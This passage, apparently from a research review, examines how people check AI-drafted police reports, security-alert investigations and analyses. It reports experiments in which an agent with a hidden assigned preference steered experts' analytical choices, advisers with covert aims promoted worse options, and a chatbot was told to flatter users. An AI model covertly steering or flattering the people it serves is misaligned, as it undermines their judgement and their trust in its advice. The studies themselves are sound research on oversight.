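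The comparison with phone dictation leaves out how much the officer has decided before the report is written. An officer who dictates a report has already decided what happened and how to put it, so checking the typed version mostly means looking for words that came out wrong. Draft One also selects and describes facts from what other people said on the recording, so the officer has more to check and has done less of the thinking beforehand.

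Axon also has evidence from its own study that Draft One narratives score significantly better than officer-only narratives on terminology and coherence (Axon, 2024). Both are measures of writing quality, and a report can score well on them while placing an officer at the wrong scene.

### Why officers didn't save time

Axon's publicity for the launch of Draft One quoted an officer whose agency had cut report-writing time by 82%. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested whether the tool saved police time in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The officers with the tool watched a 17-minute training video that repeatedly stressed checking the drafts. The researchers then measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

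The table gives the tool's estimated effect in minutes. A negative number means reports took less time. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports included | Usual time without AI | Effect of Draft One | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| Without the longest 5% | 47 | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 | +2 | −6 to +10 |
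| Under one hour | 30 | 0 | −3 to +4 |

The main result, in the first row, is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. The comparisons in the other rows are more informative, though the researchers had not planned them in advance, and suggest that the tool saved a few minutes at best on most reports.

Adams and colleagues also analysed 6,084 reports from a full year, comparing how each group's times changed after the tool arrived, and again found no significant saving. At least eight months of that data must come from before the trial, because training took place in May 2024 and the paper appeared that September. The larger sample gives a better picture of how long reports took before the trial, but it can't show what happens once officers have used the tool for a year.

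The lack of time savings means that most officers probably weren't signing their drafts unread, unless they often skipped the tool or spent the spare time on other things. If the narrative normally takes 20 of the 47 minutes, officers who signed their drafts unread would have finished nearly 20 minutes sooner, and the trial should have detected a saving that large.

Techdirt reports that officers in the trial spent significant time removing irrelevant information, fixing inaccuracies and adding important facts that the AI had missed. Barter, a Manchester lieutenant and one of the researchers, said it was "just easier to type the report themselves". According to EFF, police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and their deputy chief said reviewing the drafts had cut into the time saved.

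But the Manchester study recorded only when reports started and ended, not edits or errors, and Adams told KQED he couldn't yet say why the tool saved no time. The paper suggests other explanations. Many officers already used templates for common offences, so the AI may have replaced text that took little time to write. Draft One also didn't fill in the separate fields where officers have to enter details of every person and piece of property.

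In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast from the research institute RTI International, Adams says that about half the officers who used the tool nevertheless reported that it had saved them time. He attributes this to confirmation bias. He may be right, but the average effect could also be zero because the tool sped some officers up and slowed others down.

Most departments want the tool so they can save time, but it saves the most time for the officers who check least. Manchester decided not to buy it. A department that has already paid for it may instead decide that its officers are spending too long on review.

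Checking may also decline with practice. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association predicts that an officer will check the first few drafts in detail and pay less attention after dozens of seemingly accurate ones. This is only a prediction, but it fits Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters paid less attention when they had a better AI. The Manchester trial lasted a few months at most, while the tool was new and the training recent, so the officers were probably at their most careful.

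Officers who review a report, even carefully, may remember the incident less well than if they had written the report themselves. Adams, a former police officer, argues on the podcast that their memories will be weaker when they testify a year later. He would have officers supply notes or an outline first, let the AI turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence. Starting with their own account should also make errors easier to notice, because officers can compare the draft with it.

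### Supervisors reading the finished reports

Draft framing applies only to the officer. A supervisor receives a signed report, which looks like any other finished document.

In a later experiment, Adams and colleagues asked 92 supervisors, who had been approving reports for an average of almost 22 years, to assess 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had written 20 of them with Draft One, according to a summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes such tools. The supervisors did not know which ones, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance.

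They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. The estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Overall quality did not differ reliably, and supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group. The AI-assisted reports also used longer words and were harder to read. This fits Axon's claim about terminology but makes the terminology seem less of an advantage.

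The accuracy result was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the researchers tested several qualities, so one result of that size could easily occur by chance. All six estimates for individual qualities favoured the reports written without AI, which the researchers treat as further evidence (p = 0.031). That calculation assumes the six results are independent, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably rate it lower on every quality. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, which may differ from how accurate it was.

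Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect when a draft starts from a transcript, but approved them just as often. The researchers come close to saying that supervisors noticed this and approved the reports anyway. But if each report got a similar number of assessments, only about 90 were of AI-assisted reports, so the true approval rates could differ by around ten percentage points either way. The supervisors were also strict, rejecting almost four reports in five.

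A supervisor's job is to find what is wrong or missing in a report, whoever wrote it, so failing to recognise AI writing is not in itself a failure of oversight. But a supervisor who can't recognise it can't give AI-drafted reports extra scrutiny unless they are labelled. Even an experienced supervisor would have had to go back to the footage to learn that the woman in the Australian case had said "no threats".

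### Two rulings in Arizona

A judge reading a police report has even less information to rely on. In November 2026, news outlets reported that Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, had questioned AI-assisted reports in two cases. He was deciding whether police had probable cause, the reasonable grounds needed to hold a suspect.

ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* describes the first case, which followed an arrest for drunk driving on 29 October. A state trooper reported a car travelling at over 100 mph, a smell of alcohol and open containers. The trooper had used Truleo, a competitor to Draft One. The report ended with a notice that AI had helped to generate it and that all the facts came from the officer's own account, which was not attached. Fenzel wrote that he couldn't tell which factual claims an AI had written and was "unable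 to determine probable cause at this time", and he released the suspect.

The order did not end the case. Hindustan Times reports that the suspect missed an arraignment on 12 November and still faced the charges.

The second case did involve Draft One. Police in the town of Gilbert arrested a woman on 12 November after relatives accused her of damaging property and holding a knife in front of someone's face. The officer included most of Axon's standard signed statement. ABC15 reports that Fenzel found probable cause for two misdemeanours but not for felony assault, because, according to the report, the woman made no specific threats and did not move towards the alleged victim. Separately, he gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. The county attorney's office then referred the charges to the town's prosecutor.

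AI was the deciding issue only in the first order, and both orders came from one commissioner at an early stage of a case. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county raising the same concern. Arizona's Supreme Court has asked a committee to recommend standards for how judges themselves use AI, with a status report due by 1 March 2027.

Fenzel complained that the notices did not show how much the AI had written. That amount matters, but it is an imperfect guide to reliability, because a report that an AI wrote and an officer checked line by line against the footage could be more accurate than one an officer typed from memory at the end of a shift. The state police say their policy requires troopers to review drafts against body-camera footage (Pereira and Watts, *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*). The notice in the report did not mention this.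 A short statement of what the trooper had compared with the footage would have been more useful to a judge than a general assurance.

Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office had sent police a sample disclosure for officers to state that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer provided all the facts. That could be true when an officer types notes and asks an AI to tidy them, but it would often be false for Draft One, which can add facts from the recording, as it did with the colour of the car in Oklahoma City.

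The rulings could also discourage disclosure. Both reports attracted this scrutiny because the officers admitted using AI, and an officer who had said nothing might have avoided it. A court that wants officers to label AI-drafted reports honestly needs a rule requiring them to do so.

### California's requirement to keep the first draft

California's SB 524 requires police reports written fully or partly with AI to name the program and state prominently that the writer used AI, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*. The officer must also sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)* lists it as in force since 1 January 2026.

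Clinics in California can leave out the AI notice once a professional has read a message, but police must include both the notice and the signature. The signature also commits officers to more than Axon's default wording does, because they vouch for the facts and not just for their recollection of them.

The law also requires departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it used. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so presumably a defence lawyer could not treat a mistake in it as the officer's own claim. This gives the word "draft" a legal meaning, since the officer is answerable only for the version they sign.

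Much still depends on officers' review of the drafts. Los Angeles police have agreed to a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a report-drafting tool, and told the city's police commission that officers would have to review reports before submitting them. San Diego's police department banned officers from writing reports with AI in 2026, then in July asked companies for information about tools that could help them do it. It was still exploring the idea in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026).

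SB 524 makes it possible to measure how well such reviews work. A researcher could compare the first draft and the signed report with the footage, then count the AI's errors, how many of them the officer corrected, and how many correct statements the officer made worse. Studies of doctors using AI drafts in real clinics have mostly lacked these detection and false alarm rates, which here would come from real cases instead of planted mistakes.

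The law does not require anyone to do this, and the records would have gaps. Draft One saves the original draft but not the edited versions in between, and it does not store the details an officer dictates or types beforehand. If the first draft gives the wrong colour for a car and nobody mentions a colour on the recording, a researcher couldn't tell whether the AI invented it or the officer supplied it.

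## Analysts working with AI investigations and recommendations

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares AI drafts with the reports that people signed in 108 computer security cases from a large university. These drafts go further than a police narrative because each one contains an investigation of a possible break-in, a verdict and a recommended response. They are analyses in substance, although the people who use them can edit every word.

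### An AI that investigates security alerts

A security operations centre watches an organisation's network for intrusions. Detection software raises alerts, and analysts decide whether each one reflects a real attack. Most are triggered by something harmless that happens to match a rule. An analyst typically looks up the outside address in several reputation databases, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and finds out whose machine it is. The analyst then writes a report and closes the alert's ticket.

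Two doctoral students worked as analysts in the university's centre for about 14 months and built an AI agent, the Companion, that performs the same lookups and drafts the closing report. During the last four months, other analysts could use it on tickets of their choice. The centre's managers chose only experienced analysts for this, to reduce the chance of missed mistakes. The researchers told these analysts to treat the output as decision support, not as authoritative judgment. This is close to calling the output a draft, but everyone got the same briefing, so the study can't show whether the framing made a difference.

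Six analysts took part, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The results therefore describe the habits of very few people.

### Measuring draft reuse

Draft reuse in this study is a similarity score, which is not quite the same as the share of the draft that survived. Banstola and colleagues stripped the formatting from the draft and the final report and compared them with a standard function called the token set ratio, which ignores word order and repetition. It sorts the words into those that both texts share, those found only in the draft, and those found only in the final report. From these it builds three strings: the shared words alone, the shared words plus the draft's own, and the shared words plus the report's own. It scores each pair of strings and keeps the highest score:

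similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both strings

If an analyst only deletes words, the final report has no words that aren't in the draft, so two of the strings being compared are identical. Because the highest score is kept, the function, as normally implemented, then returns 100%. Cutting a page to one paragraph would score 100%, and so would changing "the traffic is not malicious" to "the traffic is malicious". Reports that analysts wrote from scratch had a median score of 51%, because they still named the same addresses and machines as the draft.

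Median reuse was 96.7% and the mean was 85.5%. Analysts used 35 drafts verbatim, used part of another 63, and wrote 10 reports from scratch. Banstola and colleagues conclude that the decision is close to binary, with analysts taking nearly all of a draft or discarding it. Fifty-nine tickets did score 95% or higher, but the measure doesn't reflect deletions, and 21 of the 28 tickets that scored below 75% still kept some of the draft's text. Analysts therefore seem to have done more editing than "binary" suggests.

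Layout also affected the score. Median reuse was 69.8% under the Companion's original instructions and 94.2% for the 15 tickets that used a second set, in which the researchers changed only the report's layout. With instructions that analysts wrote for themselves, the median was 98.2%. Different analysts and alerts account for some of this gap, but an AI can evidently produce more reusable drafts without investigating any better.

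High reuse shows overreliance only if the drafts were wrong. If five of the 108 drafts contained a serious mistake, the reuse figures would be the same whether all five were among the ten drafts that analysts discarded or among the 35 they used verbatim. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to investigate the alerts again without seeing the drafts. Banstola and colleagues suggest this as a next step, because the analysts who used the Companion had read its reasoning and could not judge its accuracy independently.

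### What the analysts changed

In the most common edit, made to 20 of the 63 partly used drafts, the analyst pasted in essentially the whole text and changed only the recommendation. Across all 108 tickets, analysts removed the recommended action 34 times. Median reuse on those tickets was still 94.2%, so the similarity score barely reflected the removal.

Banstola and colleagues therefore also compared the verdicts. The table shows how often analysts filed the same verdict as the Companion and how often they struck out its recommendation. (The agreement figures for benign and malicious verdicts follow from the study's published totals.)

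| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed the same verdict | Analyst struck out the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |

The analysts changed a third of the verdicts, so they clearly weren't accepting whatever they received. They often had good reasons. Of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as benign, 15 came from a rule that flags a particular way of making a private computer reachable from the internet. This might look alarming in a bank, but the analysts knew that university students do it all the time, and the Companion lacked that information.

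However, analysts made 34 verdicts less alarming and only two more alarming, and they never added an action that the Companion hadn't recommended. They accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Most alerts are harmless, so all 38 may well have been right. But a wrong benign verdict is the most harmful mistake in this job, because the ticket is closed while a real intruder stays on the network. It is also the hardest to notice, much like the events that Skitka's students missed when their flight aid failed to alert them. A better test would include some real or simulated attacks that the Companion had labeled benign, and count how many the analysts caught.

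The study does record two Companion errors that analysts caught. In one case, the alert linked to a page about a piece of malware to explain why the detection rule existed, and the Companion reported the malware as though it were on the user's machine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. In the other, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its lookups, and the analyst discovered this by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take the second case as a sign that analysts remained vigilant, but it is only one case, and on 91 of the 108 tickets the analyst sent the Companion no messages after the opening request. Similarly, in Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, users questioned Claude's reasoning less when it produced a document.

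Analysts who wrote nothing in the chat may still have checked the Companion's work. The Companion displayed each search and its raw result as it worked, and analysts attached their own screenshots to 51 of the reports, so they had looked at something themselves on nearly half the tickets. But two of the three heaviest users typically closed a ticket in under ten minutes, including the Companion's investigation time, which left little time to repeat much of the work.

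The analysts came to use the Companion because they could see its evidence. At first it reported its lookup results as text, and analysts wouldn't accept them even when they were correct. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. After analysts had barely used the Companion for four weeks, the researchers had the software attach screenshots of the database pages, which the language model could not have made up. By the last four weeks, analysts were running 48% of the centre's tickets through the Companion.

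A screenshot shows what a database returned, but not whether the result matters to the case. A screenshot of the Companion's malware lookup would have been genuine. The mistake was in linking that malware to the user's machine, and an analyst could find it only by following the argument.

### An agent with a secret preference

The security study can't show how much the Companion's reasoning influenced the analysts' own, because nobody knows what they would have concluded without it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial that measures this kind of influence directly. The paper starts from the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

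*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which 50 people experienced in causal inference (statistical methods for working out what causes what) spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that had run an advice programme for some of its farms. The analysts had to estimate how much the programme raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it.

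They faced four decisions along the way, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare how much each group changed over time |
| Whose benefit to estimate | All member farms | Only the farms that enrolled |
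| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |

These choices can decide the outcome. Imagine that the programme raised yield per hectare by 5%, but farms spent more on fertiliser, so yield per dollar rose by only 2%. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language report on the trial, the cooperative's threshold for a worthwhile gain was 3 to 4%. In this example, the first measure supports extending the programme and the second supports ending it. Both measures are valid, and which one suits the cooperative depends on whether its farms are shorter of land or money.

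For each participant, separate coin flips determined which option the agent would favour in each of four decisions and in the final recommendation. In hidden instructions, the researchers gave the agent these preferences and told it to argue honestly, not to distort the data, and to change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. None of the participants guessed that the agent's position had been assigned, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

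The design is strong because coin flips decided which option the agent argued for, regardless of merit. If the agent's opinion had no effect, participants would have matched it about 50% of the time. Without the coin flips, agreement would be weak evidence that the agent influenced the expert, since they can agree because both see that one option is better.

They matched it 86% of the time.

### What the registered measures show

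The researchers registered four measures publicly, which limits how freely they could pick out flattering results afterwards. KIberblick notes that they did this after the first 17 participants had started, so the protection is weaker than usual. The main measure, which they call the flip rate, is the difference that the agent's preference made to the choice between options A and B:

flip rate = P(chose A | agent favoured A) − P(chose A | agent favoured B)

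The flip rate was 72 percentage points. The 86% figure follows from it, because the share of choices that match the agent is half of (1 + flip rate), or half of 1.72. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently. Participants would have made the other 28% regardless, and half of those matched the agent by chance.

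| Registered measure | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The first effect is so large that the late registration and the small sample hardly matter. It was also fairly consistent across the decisions. Obozrevatel reports agreement rates from 81%, on whose benefit to estimate, to 92%, on what to measure.

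The evidence that the agent changed positions people had already taken comes from fewer cases. KIberblick reports that the agent gave its view first on 77% of decisions. The participant therefore spoke first on perhaps 46 of about 200, and the agent would have disagreed with only about half of those. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, people switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

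The direct effect on the final recommendation is much less clear. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of participants recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that the p-value of 0.069 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double it. An unadjusted analysis gave 0.037, also one-sided. This is weak evidence that an agent arguing for a conclusion changes what people recommend.

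The agent may still have influenced the conclusion through the earlier steps. The agent's four assigned preferences on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of recommendations among participants who recommended either extending or ending the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The difference is about ten people at most, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so the 82% could easily be too high. But this kind of influence is plausible, because by the time participants reached the recommendation they had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, and most of the choices behind the estimate had matched the agent's preferences.

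The security analysts made most of their changes to the verdict and the recommendation, which come at the end of a report, and usually kept the investigation that led to them. If the trial is a guide, someone who reconsiders only the conclusion may be too late to affect the choices that produced it.

### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

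The low figure doesn't show that people were hiding anything. Someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will naturally give reasons for that choice, not say who suggested it. People also repeat a colleague's good argument without attribution. Obozrevatel reports the more telling result that the agent influenced people who considered the recommendation their own about as much as people who gave the agent most of the credit. Asking people how much they relied on an AI would therefore not have identified the ones who followed it most.

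Experts were poor at judging such influence before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The listed price affected the professionals' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted this, but the professionals largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the property's features and their own judgment.

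### Deference is not the same as missing an error

Deference here means choosing an option because the AI favours it, while missing an error means accepting something that is wrong. The teachers who left an unfair grade in place and the doctors who sent the message about a stomach virus missed errors, because a correct answer existed. In Anthropic's trial both options were defensible, so there was no error to miss, and the usual calculations of detection rates and appropriate reliance don't apply.

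TecnoAndroid makes the fair reply that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. The participants knew their statistical methods but were new to the subject, and many probably had no view about yield per hectare until the agent offered one. If two options are equally good, an analyst loses nothing by taking the one that someone has just made a good case for. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or merely went along.

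The reply shows that following the agent could be reasonable for each participant, but not that the expert's judgment settled the question. Most people found the agent's case good enough whichever option it argued for. The two cases can't both have been the stronger one, so what people chose depended mainly on which case they heard. A person who had weighed both sides might also have followed the agent, but KIberblick reports that on 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom presented the other side unprompted, and the researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

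The trial probably overstates how strongly agents influence experts in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, and used a single task with invented data. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. Experts who know their subject may have firmer views, as the security analysts did about students' computers. Those analysts rejected a third of the Companion's verdicts, while the trial participants went against their agent only 14% of the time. The tasks were very different, but familiarity with the local facts could explain much of the gap.

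Using the agent may also have prevented mistakes. Mediafax reports that three of the 50 people who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without it. The second group had less experience, so the comparison is unreliable. Still, deferring to an AI on judgment calls can reduce outright errors, which might satisfy a manager who only wants competent work.

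Deferring to an AI is dangerous when it favours a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people advice on everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had four options, one of them designed to be the best. In the financial decisions, AI advisers with a hidden aim to promote a worse option raised people's preference for it by up to 38 percentage points. In those decisions, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one.

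TecnoAndroid describes a related set of five experiments with 3,132 people, in which the AI's suggestions on difficult questions were deliberately wrong. Participants could always answer that they didn't know, but they chose that option much less often when they saw the suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. These experiments did measure errors, and they suggest that people still tend to follow an AI when its advice is bad. But the participants were not expert analysts with an hour to examine the data, so the figures may not apply to that group.

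### Editing a document without examining its reasoning

Neither the security study nor Anthropic's trial varied the label on the AI's work, so neither directly tests the effect of the word "draft". They do suggest that its effect may be limited. A draft label encourages people to treat a document as theirs to change. The security analysts already did this, and some rewrote the Companion's instructions to get the report they wanted. The trial participants had even more ownership, since they were producing their own analysis with an agent's help. Although people in both studies could change anything, the trial participants let the agent settle most of their methods, and the security analysts usually kept the AI's investigation even when they rejected its recommendation.

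A reviewer can easily do the same with the supplier memo. Suppose the AI reported the late-delivery rate correctly but averaged it over three years, even though the supplier's record got much worse in the last six months. A manager who reads the memo as a draft might confirm the figure against the delivery log, tidy the wording and soften the recommendation. By most standards she would have checked the memo properly, but without asking why it covers three years. KIberblick makes a similar point about software teams, that reviewers who look only for errors won't find a choice like this because it isn't an error.

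Before putting his name on an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why each choice fits the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives, which is a stricter standard than finding no errors. Knowing how the conclusion might change matters most to whoever acts on the report. If yield per hectare favours extending the programme and yield per dollar favours ending it, the cooperative needs to see both results to know that the recommendation depends on the measure, even if the analyst has sound reasons for preferring one.

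The risk grows when many analysts use the same model. KIberblick reports that, without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Two teams that analysed the cooperative's data separately with this agent would therefore tend to make the same choices and reach the same recommendation. The cooperative might take their agreement as independent confirmation, even though both teams had mostly adopted the agent's defaults.

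## Warnings, forced questions and checking aids

A draft label signals that a text needs checking but doesn't help people check it. An employer could also warn readers about a particular fault of the AI, make them answer a question before they accept its output, or give them something to check it against. Four trials published in 2026 tested such measures. None included a draft label, so they can't show whether these measures work better than a label. But three recorded how people handled wrong output, which most of the research on labels did not.

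### Warning people about flattery

Sycophantic AI agrees with users and flatters them even when they are wrong, and lawmakers have proposed warning labels as a remedy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such labels on 2,610 people. Each person sent a chatbot eight messages about a real dispute from their own life. The researchers had told the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

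About a quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second warned that it might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how each banner changed the answers, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows.

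| Outcome | AI notice | Flattery warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

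Both flattery warnings reliably but slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. The largest effect was −0.18, meaning the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of the group with no banner. None of the banners reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that a warning had no effect, so the researchers also set an equivalence test in advance. They would conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference if the largest plausible improvement was below 0.15 standard deviations. An improvement means a weaker belief in being right or more willingness to repair. Only two of the six comparisons clearly pass. Both are for willingness to repair, with upper limits of 0.14 for the AI notice and 0.09 for the warning with harms. For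 belief in being right, the AI notice's upper limit rounds to 0.15. The other three are inconclusive.

The contrast in the paper's title is therefore less sharp than it sounds. The warning that mentioned harms lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief in being right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The data show that any protection was small, but not how much the flattery influenced people in the first place, because nobody in this trial talked to a chatbot that didn't flatter them.

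Warnings might work better when people can check the output. Someone who has fallen out with a friend has no record to consult, and the banner didn't tell them which of the chatbot's remarks to doubt. A manager who knows that an AI tends to favour renewing contracts could look for reasons not to renew. But Skitka's students could check their flight aid against the gauges, and the word "Verify" beside each instruction still made no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues wonder whether the common notice that a chatbot may make mistakes is just as weak. They also suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and none of the banners reduced that feeling.

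### Making people answer a question first

Doctors and pilots had checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" long before they had AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea to AI under the name "cognitive forcing functions". The experiment recruited 200 people online, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. Forcing functions did more to stop people following bad recommendations than explaining the AI's recommendations, which was the usual remedy at the time. But there was a trade-off between how well people did with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

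Later researchers looked for gentler versions. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They relied less on wrong suggestions when the AI gave only part of its explanation. These tasks have short answers, whereas a person reviewing a memo has to judge a long document and how the AI wrote it.

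Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on work of that kind. They gave 214 people five pieces of AI writing to review, including an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay and a tidied set of council minutes, each with the plan the AI had followed. The researchers had planted one error in each of three plans, and the drafts repeated these errors. One plan contained a wrong step, another left out an essential step, and the third included irrelevant steps. These errors take more thought to spot than the mentions of squirrels that Axon's software can insert into police reports.

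People rated how ready the work was, completed the step for their group, then rated it again and wrote feedback.

| Condition | People | What they did between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Picked a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed |
| WhatIf | 50 | Picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed |
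| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

The assumptions question seems to suit the supplier memo well. If the manager has to say what the AI assumed when it averaged the late-delivery rate over three years, she might realise that it treated old deliveries as a good guide to recent ones.

Something similar happened in the 12 interviews that accompanied the trial. One person skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When the software asked about assumptions, they noticed that a step in the plan relied on information the AI didn't have. Interviewees also often went back to the source material to answer the questions, even if they had barely looked at it before. (Some of the benefit may have come from hints, though. People could choose from ready-made assumptions, which GPT-4o had written along with a false option.)

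People revised their ratings of readiness most often when asked the assumptions question, significantly more often than with the what-if question or no question (p = 0.03 for each). But these comparisons treat each person's five reviews as unrelated. When Ghosh and colleagues accounted for differences between people, the gaps were no longer significant. A revised rating is also a weak sign of good checking, because the person may have wrongly decided that a flawed draft was ready.

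It is unclear whether reliance on bad output fell. People accepted flawed work least often after the assumptions question and most often after the what-if question. That difference was significant (p = 0.008), and the published effect size implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions question may have reduced reliance on bad output, the what-if question may have increased it, or each may have had a small effect. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this comparison doesn't support a claim that strong.

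An appendix to the paper gives a statistical model of how often people correctly judged whether the work contained an error, adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The estimates are 33% with the assumptions question and 52% with no question, the reverse of the order in the main results. The paper nevertheless describes the two analyses as consistent.

The most likely explanation is that the model predicts wrong judgements instead of right ones. It also shows people doing better on the flawed tasks, whereas the raw figures show them doing worse. If the outcome is reversed, the adjusted figures become 67% with the assumptions question and 48% without it, which makes the case for asking the question much stronger. Until someone corrects or repeats the analysis, the benefit of asking it is promising but unproven.

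People's opinions were a poor guide to what worked. They rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce the acceptance of flawed work. The paper reports that people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the ratings didn't differ significantly, and more of the 12 interviewees preferred the assumptions question (six) than the what-if question (four).

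A forced question can also lead people to check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes left defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these defects. Some ran generic checks that produced no useful evidence, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. The manager could likewise answer a question about assumptions with a sensible remark about currency or tax, then sign the memo.

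### Giving people something to check against

The delivery log would help her more than a question if she could find the relevant entries quickly. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of providing evidence. They asked 162 people to judge whether an AI had correctly extracted 15 details, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the details with plausible but false ones. In one article, for example, feeding predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, and the false detail was a 35% rise in breeding success.

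One group could open the full article. A second saw three passages that a search program had picked because their wording best matched the AI's answer. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
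| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
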